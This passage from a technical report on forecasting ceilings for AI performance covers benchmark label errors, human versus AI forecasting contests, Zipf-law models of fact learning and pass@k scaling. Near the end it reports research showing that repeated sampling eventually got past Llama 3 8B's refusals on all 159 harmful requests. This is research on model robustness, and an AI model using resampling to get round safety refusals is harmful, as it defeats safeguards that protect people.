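Labeling errors can limit the score a model can reach on a real benchmark. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of photographs that are difficult for image-recognition models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the mistakes made by its five most accurate models were on images that reviewers had flagged as mislabeled.

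A model that has learned a test's wrong answers can occasionally score above the ceiling for a model that answers every question correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looked for faulty questions in tests of reward models, which rate other models' answers during training. Its statistical method estimates question difficulty and model ability together, then flags questions whose results don't fit. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabeled or a matter of taste, against 3% of the rest. One leading reward model matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Probably, its training data included the test or its developers had tuned it too closely to that kind of test.

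Most audits find only some of the errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared automatic warning signs with expert review on 373 MMLU questions. The experts had found nine faulty questions, and each warning sign caught between two and four of them. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a low error rate from an automatic audit is weak evidence that the test has few errors.

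The choice of questions to audit also introduces a bias. Because reviewing every question takes a lot of work, *Jais 3* examined only those that at least one strong model had got wrong. In a test of Arabic dialects, it removed 935 of 15,675 questions (6.0%), about half of them because of a problem with the official answer. This method misses faulty questions on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Removing faulty questions only where models fail pushes scores up, so a corrected score may be somewhat too high.

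### Expert disagreement and repeated measurement

When no answer key can be trusted, forecasters often use the rate at which experts agree with one another as the highest possible score. This estimate is usually too low. Suppose experts split 90 to 10 on every question, and the official answer is whatever one randomly chosen expert said. Two experts will agree on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always gives the majority answer will score 90%. If the test's makers change only how they write the key, using the majority answer of three experts, the same model will score 97%.

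The test's makers can give the experts the missing background, let them discuss the question, and ask them again. Any disagreement this resolves came from slips or missing context. The disagreement that remains among well-informed people is the best available estimate of δu.

Testing the same model repeatedly gives a lower bound on the highest possible score. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 78.7% of attempts, but it answered 91.4% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Unless some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, the highest possible score on these questions is at least 91%, and the gap between the two figures comes from the model's inconsistency.

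Repeating the grading also helps. If two graders give the same essays quite different marks, part of every score is noise, and no model can learn to earn that part. Majumdar proves a related result for tasks with several legitimate answers. If a test compares every model with one reference answer per question, and a second run uses newly drawn references, the models' scores on the two runs can't correlate perfectly. An imperfect correlation therefore suggests that the references are unstable, but it doesn't show whether the task is ambiguous or the people who wrote the references were careless.

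### The dispute over forecasting

Predicting world events is the most contested case. It doesn't fit the three types well, because next month's election will have a definite result but nobody can add it to the prompt today. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the available information makes an event 70% likely, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% or 80% has an expected score of 0.22. The 0.21 is irreducible error, and only the extra 0.01 reflects a lack of skill.

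But the irreducible part of the score depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose a good poll would move the probability to 95% or to 45%, with even odds. Someone who has the poll can expect a score of about 0.15. A forecaster may do better by finding the poll, so the limit depends partly on how much information anyone can find before the event.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI has little room to outperform skilled people. Narayanan's slides for a talk on it distinguish three kinds of limits, which are limits of computation, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Machines overtook people at chess because people can't calculate enough, but the thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". For forecasting and persuasion, the essay argues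 that irreducible error is high and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams with simple software.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replies to the passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place that limit at the human level, which has kept rising. In 1980 the best forecasters known would have been professional pundits. By 2010 they were "superforecasters", people the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified by their unusually good records, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. At each date an observer could have assumed that no one could do better than the current leaders.

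Some direct evidence suggests a low ceiling. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander discusses a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for film revenues. Perhaps the simple models had already captured nearly everything predictable. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep their matches close. On the mostly geopolitical questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters improved on a basic guess by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports data.

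Alexander then estimates the limit on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. By analogy with past advances, Alexander puts the best possible AI between 56 and 85. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, such an AI would on average give it 54% to 62%. Alexander admits these are rough calculations, but they show that an AI could forecast far better than people and still often be wrong.

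### What the Metaculus results show

Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, in six seasons. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers choose the bots by their results on other questions, take the median or average forecast of each team, and hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. If the event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the full series.

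| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots closed a 20-point gap with the professionals in about a year. The tie could mean that both have reached the highest score the task allows, but bots that were still improving would also tie with people as they passed them. The comparison is also too imprecise to exclude a real lead, since the summer p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% range for the difference of roughly six points either side of zero. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, though the number of professionals in the top ten fell from nine in spring to six in summer.

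AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in September 2026. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But a cup is a poor way to estimate the highest possible score. The spring cup had only about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten) stresses the role of luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduced a leaderboard from 20 August with a bot in first place and people in second and third, so the order changed within weeks. With many bots entered, the luckiest will also do better than a typical one. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the best of Metaculus's own standard bots came 33rd of the 54 most active participants in the spring cup.

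Another benchmark, ForecastBench, shows how AI systems and human forecasters can tie without either being near the highest possible score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Some questions came from prediction markets, and entrants received the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 entrants, human or machine, clearly beat that price. Two forecasters who both stay close to the price will tie, whatever the highest possible score is. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim of parity, though the company sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer.

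### Telling a shared ceiling from a passing tie

The most informative test would be for Metaculus to average the two teams' past forecasts and see whether the result clearly beats each team alone, which would need no new questions. Two forecasters with the same information who have both reached the best possible expected score must give nearly the same probabilities, because only one probability minimises the expected error. If they tie but give different probabilities, both could still improve. In the earlier example, one forecaster says 60% and another 80%, and each can expect a Brier score of 0.22. Their average, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. In general, the Brier score of the average of two probabilities q1 and q2 is lower than the mean of their individual Brier scores by (q1 − q2)²/4.

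Another way to test whether forecasters have reached the ceiling is to add effort, because at the ceiling more reasoning and research should stop helping. In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. These standard bots are weaker than the leading ones, so the result shows that scores can rise above theirs, but not necessarily above those of the professionals. The same experiment on the ten best bots would be much more informative.

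Later comparisons will also help, if they use enough questions. If there is a shared ceiling, the difference should stay near zero even as new models improve at other tasks, whereas bots should pull ahead if the tie is temporary. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of 3.6 points. To cut the margin to one point, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions, which would take many seasons at the present rate. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026, which would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. If bots then beat both the new human forecasts and the market prices by a clear margin, Narayanan and Kapoor will have placed the limit too low. If stronger models, people and markets all keep arriving at almost the same probabilities, the case for a ceiling near the present level will be much stronger.

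## Predicting how fast a learner uses up a body of knowledge

A language model learns from text people have written, in which common facts appear thousands of times before some rare ones appear at all. Once a forecaster has decided that a domain is bounded and estimated its ceiling, this unevenness matters at least as much as the number of facts, because it determines how long a learner can keep improving and how its performance curve levels off.

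### A text made only of facts

The simplest useful model is the Santa Fe process, an imaginary text that consists only of statements of fact. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) uses it to connect the statistics of language with scaling laws. Each statement gives a fact's number, k, and its value, 0 or 1, as in "fact 17 is 1". A fair coin toss set each value in advance, so nobody can infer one fact from the others, but a learner that has read a fact once can predict its value at every later mention. An unknown value adds one bit to the learner's loss, the same as a coin toss, and a known value adds nothing. The learner can never predict which fact will come up next, and this uncertainty is the irreducible loss.

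Some facts come up far more often than others. The probability that a statement is about fact k is

p_k = k^(−α) / Z,

where Z is the sum of k^(−α) over all the facts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often words appear in ordinary text, with α close to 1. If α is 1.25, fact 10 comes up about 18 times less often than fact 1, and fact 1,000 about 5,600 times less often.

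The chance that t statements all miss fact k is (1 − p_k)^t, or approximately e^(−t·p_k). The next statement will present an unknown fact if it is about some fact k and all t earlier statements have missed that fact. Adding up this chance over all the facts gives

u(t) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^t.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the same formula for a learner that does nothing but store examples and look them up.

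A shortcut shows how u(t) behaves. Facts with a probability well above 1/t have almost certainly come up already, and those well below 1/t almost certainly haven't. The boundary lies at the fact whose probability is exactly 1/t, which is number k* = (t/Z)^(1/α). What the learner still lacks is roughly everything beyond k*. If there are infinitely many facts, their total probability is about k*^(−(α−1)) / ((α−1)Z), and substituting k* gives

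u(t) ∝ t^(−(α−1)/α).

With α = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so every tenfold increase in reading removes 37% of the remaining error. The infinite version works only if α is greater than 1, because otherwise the probabilities can't add up to 1.

### What a finite stock changes

Now suppose there are only a million facts, still with α = 1.25. The rarest has a probability of about 7 × 10^−9, so it comes up roughly once in 1.4 × 10^8 statements. The table shows the chance that the next fact is unknown.

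| Statements read | Infinitely many facts | One million facts | One million facts, with 0.028 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.272 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| 10^5 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| 10^7 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| 10^8 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10^9 | 0.017 | 0.0000006 | 0.028 |

Until nearly 10^8 statements, the finite curve is a power law with exponent 0.2, shifted down by an almost constant 0.028. That constant is about the share of mentions that would go to facts beyond the millionth if the stock were infinite. At around 1.4 × 10^8 statements, the learner starts to run out of facts to learn, and the remaining error falls exponentially. After a billion statements, fewer than a hundred of the million facts are still unknown.

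The last column matters because a forecaster sees the loss, not u(t). The loss includes the irreducible part E, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same data. If the stock is finite, the fitting procedure sets E 0.028 bits too low, and the points then lie on a straight line on a log-log plot, just as they would for an infinite stock. A straight line is therefore no evidence that knowledge is unlimited. It also produces a bad forecast, because the fitted curve keeps falling towards a floor that the real loss can never reach.

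If the forecaster knows the lowest error the learner can reach, for example on a test where a perfect score is possible, the difference shows much earlier. At 10^5 statements, the learner with a finite stock already has 24% less error left than the one with an infinite stock. With the finite stock, the next tenfold increase in reading halves the remaining error and the one after that removes about 61% of what is left, while each increase would remove 37% with an infinite stock. An error curve that steepens on a logarithmic plot is a sign that the knowledge is about to run out.

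Simple models with a fixed number of parameters give exponents of 1/2 or 1, but measured exponents are usually smaller. Hutter therefore conjectures that any explanation of the smaller exponents needs data of unbounded complexity. That may be true of a curve that continues forever, but nobody has observed one, and a million facts are enough to produce a curve that looks the same over five orders of magnitude.

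In general, a stock of K facts lasts for about Z·K^α statements. With α = 1.25, ten times as many facts last about eighteen times as long. The result is sensitive to α. A million facts last about 3 × 10^7 statements if α is 1.1 and 2.6 × 10^9 if it is 1.5.

To convert a number of statements into an amount of training text, a forecaster also needs to know what share of the text is about the domain. Suppose a statement takes 20 tokens and one token in ten thousand is about the domain. A learner would then use up the million facts with α = 1.25 after about 28 trillion tokens of general text. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier scaling table had 20 trillion training tokens, so it would still have a little left to learn.

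If all facts were equally common, a learner would run out of new ones much sooner. Hutter shows that with K equally common facts, the error after t statements is about e^(−t/K), with no power law. With a million such facts, a learner will know all but 0.005% of them after reading ten million statements. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes the same comparison between equal frequencies and Zipf's law.

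Because some facts appear much more often than others, a learner's measured progress also depends on how a test selects its questions. After 100,000 statements in the million-fact example, the learner knows only about 11,000 facts (1.1%), but these are mostly the common ones, so it already knows the fact in 92% of new statements. A benchmark drawn from ordinary text would therefore look nearly saturated, even though the learner would score only about 1% on an exam that weighted every fact equally.

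### From facts to skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to skills. They propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a habit such as closing a quotation. In their model, how often quanta help with prediction follows Zipf's law, and networks learn the most useful quanta first.

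The model gives one exponent for data and another for network size. If each quantum needs the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can learn a number of quanta proportional to N. The error from the quanta it has not learned falls as N^(−(α−1)). If each quantum needs a certain number of examples, the data exponent is (α−1)/α, as in the Santa Fe process. In this model, smooth scaling curves are averages over many sudden gains, each too small to see in the total.

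To test this, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 1.4. In each subtask, the network receives 100 bits and has to learn from examples which three of them matter and whether the number of ones among those three is odd. The error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency with the most common first, while the average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but they had built both the separate skills and their frequencies into the problem.

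The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the openly available Pythia language models and found a size exponent of 0.083, leaving out the largest of the seven models because it didn't fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the models' skills should fall with a slope of −1.083. To test this, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped tokens that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. Some groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24.

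Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of that slope at 0.2 or more, so it is consistent with the prediction but also with almost any other plausible value. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to size exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes the exponents in nearly every published scaling law. On the artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

The loss on individual tokens also rarely changed as the simplest version of the theory predicts. It dropped suddenly at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. This still fits the theory if most tokens need many quanta. Michaud and colleagues concede that assuming gradual learning might be simpler, and they say the assumption of discrete quanta is probably their riskiest. The difference matters most when forecasting performance on single tasks, because if skills are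 discrete, a capability could appear abruptly with no earlier sign in the loss.

### Predicted and measured exponents

Dębowski generalizes the argument beyond one artificial text. If facts follow Zipf's law, the number of different facts mentioned in t statements grows as t^(1/α), a pattern known as Heaps' law. Each new fact adds some information that can't be inferred from the others. The learnable information in a text therefore grows at least as fast as t^(1/α), which is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis. A learner that has read t statements can't have the information that first appears later, and this puts a lower limit on its loss.

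Researchers who compressed large collections of text estimated that the learnable information grows roughly as t^0.8, which corresponds to α = 1.25. On Dębowski's account, the data exponent should then be at most 0.2 and the size exponent at most 0.25. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size, far below these limits. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.37 for data and 0.35 for size, well above the limits. A data exponent of 0.37 would require the learnable information to grow no faster than t^0.63.

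The two sets of measurements probably disagree partly because of the floor. Fitting a formula without an irreducible loss, such as Kaplan and colleagues', to a curve that levels off gives a smaller exponent. The floor can therefore distort the exponent from which a forecaster would calculate α, as well as hide a finite stock.

The frequencies of words don't settle the value of α either. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two collections of text, below the 1 that an infinite stock requires. Their model has a finite vocabulary and predicts each word from the one before. With an exponent below 1, making the model wider barely helps until its width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. The error due to limited width disappears once the width reaches the number of different words in the data. However,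 the facts expressed in a text may follow a different law from its vocabulary.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the data exponent without assuming a stock of facts. It proposes that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. The correlation between two words n tokens apart weakens as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise has a size of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). When a model already uses n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token that more context could remove is proportional to n^(−γ). Combining this with the distance limit gives a data exponent of γ/(2β).

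Cagnetta and colleagues measured β directly from the text and γ from the accuracy of trained models' predictions with different amounts of context. For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions matched the learning curves of models trained on the same text, without being fitted to those curves. However, the models were small and used only a few dozen tokens of context effectively, whereas current models can process more than 100,000.

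| Prediction | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues: training steps, artificial problem | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| The same theory: data, calculated from Besiroglu and colleagues' size exponent | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dębowski: data | At most 0.20 | 0.095 (Kaplan), 0.37 (Besiroglu) |
| Dębowski: size | At most 0.25 | 0.076 (Kaplan), 0.35 (Besiroglu) |
| Cagnetta and colleagues: data, TinyStories | 0.185 ± 0.013 | Compatible over most of the range |
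| Cagnetta and colleagues: data, Wikipedia | 0.141 ± 0.025 | Compatible |

The theory with the best match doesn't involve counting facts. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. It analyses artificial languages whose grammatical rules follow Zipf's law. The frequencies of the rules determine the exponent when the learner has to classify whole sentences, as they do in the Santa Fe process, but not when it has to predict the next token. The loss of a language model may therefore be a poor measure of how many facts it still has to learn, even if the facts themselves follow Zipf's law exactly.

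In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) also assume a stock of facts, and they study what limits how much of it a learner acquires. They call the boundary k* the frontier. Data, network size and training time each limit how far the frontier can move, and the loss depends mainly on the tightest of these limits. In their tests on an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the frontier moved with data as the theory predicts. It grew with network size N only as N^0.53, so doubling the network added about 44% more patterns rather than 100%. A learner can therefore stop improving with most of the stock unlearned because the network is too small or the training too short.

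### How much a model can store

Whether a network is too small for a domain depends on how much information each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by inventing up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They generated these details at random, so they could calculate how many bits the collection contained. They then trained models on biographies of these people and worked out how many of the bits each model learned.

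Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit per parameter if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A trillion-parameter model could hold about 140 times as many bits.

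In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of random strings, instead of biographies, until the amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another type of small transformer and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. These numbers aren't fully comparable, since recalling a person's employer and compressing a random string are different tasks. A reasonable range for forecasts is about 1 to 4 bits per parameter.

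Even the lowest estimate leaves plenty of room for most bounded domains. The licensing exam described earlier had a syllabus of 400,000 words. At a generous 10 bits per word, that is 4 million bits, which would fit into 5 million parameters at 0.8 bits each, or 0.0005% of a trillion-parameter model. The million coin-toss values in the Santa Fe example would need little more than a million parameters. In both cases, a shortage of mentions in the training data would limit what the model learned long before its capacity did.

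A model's size becomes a constraint when the goal is for it to know every recorded fact. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size. Repeated training also increases the number, but the gains level off. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), that work implies that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Wikidata contains only some of the facts people have published.

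These limits apply to facts that a model can't infer from anything else. Morris and colleagues found that when the training text contained more information than a model could hold, the model memorized less of each example and began to learn general patterns. A domain's recorded examples can therefore contain far more bits than a model must store, as they did in Hex.

### Rare is not the same as difficult

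Nearly all the calculations based on a stock of facts assume that a learner picks up common things before rare ones, and Zou and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for isolated facts. A learner can't know a randomly assigned birth date before reading it, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results show that a fact mentioned 100 times takes up more of a model's space than one mentioned 1,000 times. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization* also reports that models struggle to memorize rare facts.

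A skill can appear often in text and still be hard. Long multiplication is in every school curriculum, yet people still find it hard to do in their heads. The name of a village's only pub may appear once on the internet, but anyone who reads it has learned it. If a test included both, ranking the questions by their frequency in text would wrongly make the pub's name the harder one.

Even when two skills are equally hard, frequency affects learning time less than the simple theory predicts. If learning time depended only on the number of examples, a skill ten times rarer would take ten times as long to learn. In the artificial problem of Michaud and colleagues, learning time grew only as p^(−0.81), so a skill ten times rarer would take about six and a half times as long. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small network trained on two such subtasks, one ten times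 rarer than the other, took only about twice as long to learn the rarer one.

Liu and colleagues trace this to the training algorithm. In plain gradient descent, each skill changes the parameters in proportion to its frequency, so rare skills progress slowly throughout. Other algorithms adjust the size of the steps. With these, the common skill determines nearly every step until the network has learned it, and then the rare skill gets full-size steps. Adam, a widely used algorithm, falls between these extremes. With an algorithm of the second kind, the exponents for training time and network size should be about equal. The exponents in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, 0.37 and 0.35, are closer to this than to the quantization model's prediction.

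This speed-up applies when a network has enough examples of a rare skill but hasn't yet learned from them. It doesn't help with a fact that is missing from the training text. Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when a finite stock of skills runs out, using 1,000 skills that had to share space in a model of adjustable size. The loss followed a power law while the model was small, then dropped suddenly at about 600 dimensions, when the model had room for nearly all the skills. They doubt that anyone could see such a drop in today's language models, which they believe are still too small to hold everything in their training text.

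Skills can also depend on one another. Liu and colleagues found that a network may start learning a skill only after it has finished learning another skill that it builds on. A student who can't yet add won't learn multiplication, however many examples of it they see. The quantization model treats every quantum as independent, so it leaves out these dependencies, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

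The surrounding text also affects how much a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much worthless text, while still showing each useful fact 100 times, and the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they marked the start of useful passages with a special token, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, capacity fell by only a factor of two, even though the facts were no more common than before.

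Developers can also change how often each fact appears. In the million-fact example, a learner that reads ordinary text needs about 1.6 billion statements to bring the expected number of unlearned facts down to one. If a developer rearranged the text so that every fact came up equally often, about 14 million statements would be enough. A forecast based on how often a subject appears on the internet can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred if a company teaches that subject deliberately.

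A forecaster can check whether frequency or difficulty limits a model's performance by varying one and keeping the other fixed. To vary frequency, the forecaster can ask for the birth dates of more and less famous people, since these questions are equally difficult but their answers appear in text at different rates. To vary difficulty, the forecaster can set arithmetic problems with different numbers of steps, using freshly chosen numbers so that all the problems are equally unfamiliar. If the model's errors are concentrated among the obscure people, more text about them should help, and the calculations for a finite stock apply. If the errors are concentrated among the long problems, the forecaster has to measure difficulty directly, because counting mentions will not predict when the model will solve them.

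## Measuring how difficulty is spread across tasks

Researchers can estimate how hard a task is for language models from which models succeed and which fail, but not just by reading the task. The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It puts the difficulty of every item (a single question or task) and the capability of every test-taker on one scale. The chance of success then follows the logistic curve introduced earlier, 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d))), where x is capability, d is difficulty and k is the slope.

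With a slope of 1, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item at its own level, a 73% chance if the item is one unit easier, and an 88% chance if it is two units easier.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) compares four versions of the theory. The simplest gives each item only a difficulty. The next adds a slope, the third also adds a guessing floor, and the fourth also adds an upper limit, which is the ceiling c for a single item. On a four-option question, the floor is 25%, the success rate of random guessing.

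The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose all items have a slope of 1. Model A gets 88% on one set of equally difficult items and 27% on another, so its capability is two units above the first difficulty and one unit below the second, and the sets are three units apart. Model B took only the harder set and got 50%, which puts it one unit above model A. It should get about 95% on the easier set. With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together.

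### Benchmark scores as averages

A benchmark score is an average over items, so how it rises depends on both how fast models improve and how much the items differ in difficulty. The table shows expected scores on three imaginary benchmarks whose items all have a slope of 1. In the first two, the difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one and 3 in the other. In the third, half the items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 20.

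| Capability | Narrow spread (0.5) | Wide spread (3) | Half at 0, half at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 87% | 72% | 44% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% | 49% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 96% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 4.6 units of capability on the narrow benchmark and 8.9 on the wide one. Raising the chance of solving a single item by the same amount takes 4.4, so the narrow benchmark behaves almost like one item. If capability grew steadily, progress would look about half as fast to a forecaster watching only the wide benchmark as to one watching only the narrow benchmark.

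The third benchmark stays at about 50% while capability rises from 5 to 15. Up to a capability of 10, its scores are practically identical to those of a benchmark capped at 50% because half its answer keys are wrong. A logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling would fit those scores almost perfectly but wrongly put the ceiling at 50%. To find the mistake, someone would have to check whether a person can solve the unsolved items.

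A shallow curve is also ambiguous. If the items have slope k and their difficulties have standard deviation s, the benchmark's own slope is approximately

k / √(1 + k²s²/2.9).

For the wide benchmark this is 0.49. A benchmark of equally difficult items, each with a slope of 0.49, would have almost the same curve. A model that scores 50% on that benchmark has an even chance of solving each item, whereas a model that scores 50% on the wide benchmark nearly always solves the easy items and nearly always fails the hard ones.

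### Repeated attempts

Giving the model more attempts at each item can distinguish these two cases. If an item counts as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the model solves 99.9% of the equally difficult items but 81% of those that vary widely in difficulty. Even with a hundred attempts, it fails to solve about 5% of the second group.

Real benchmarks behave more like the second group. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave a model repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If its chance had been 15.9% on every problem, it would have solved 99% of them within 27 attempts. Instead, each tenfold increase in attempts removed only about 24% of the remaining failures.

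Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why progress is so slow. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of failing t times in a row is (1 − p)^t, which falls exponentially as t grows. They confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse, where success meant getting past the refusal. But the failure rate averaged across tasks usually followed a power law, which falls much more slowly.

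The difference comes from problems with tiny success rates. Let f(p) describe how common each success rate is among the problems. The average failure rate after t attempts is

F(t) = ∫ (1 − p)^t f(p) dp.

For large t, (1 − p)^t is close to e^(−pt), so, as with the rare facts in the Santa Fe process, only the shape of f near zero still matters. Suppose it is f(p) ≈ A·p^(b−1) there, for some constants A and b. Substituting z = pt gives

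F(t) ≈ A·t^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz.

The integral no longer depends on t, so the failure rate falls as t^(−b). The smaller b is, the more problems have success rates close to zero and the less each extra attempt helps.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies that success rates near zero have this distribution. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that failures fall faster than any power law if tiny success rates are rare enough. The requests to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, were such a case. Every request got past its refusals within the allowed number of attempts, so no nearly impossible requests slowed the average down.

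When an item's difficulty d is far above a model's capability x, the chance of success is approximately e^(k(x − d)), where k is the slope. Making t attempts multiplies this chance by about t as long as it stays small, which is equivalent to raising capability by ln(t)/k. With a slope of 1, ten attempts are worth about 2.3 units of capability on very hard items. If the number of items also falls exponentially with difficulty, as e^(−λd), the failure rate follows a power law, t^(−b), with b = λ/k. A bell curve has fewer extremely hard items, so failures eventually fall faster than a power law. In the wide benchmark, the first tenfold increase in attempts removes 61% of the failures, and the next removes 72% of those that remain.

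The distribution of difficulty in a benchmark may be weak evidence about difficulty in the domain it comes from. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear because designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers find power laws interesting and are more likely to report them. To estimate how many hard tasks tax law contains, a forecaster would need a sample of the tasks tax lawyers actually face.

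The effect of many attempts is also hard to forecast from a few. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the measured success rates and calculate the power law from it. On artificial data, this cut the error in the exponent by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a line to the average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hardest problems more of the available attempts. But both methods require assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution.

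*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that this assumption matters even with unlimited problems. If every problem gets n attempts, the results determine only n facts about the distribution of success rates p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a fifth of the problems. With 10,000 attempts at each, it would solve nearly all of them if its success rate on them is one in a thousand, but none if the rate is zero. Ten attempts per problem would give almost the same results in either case.

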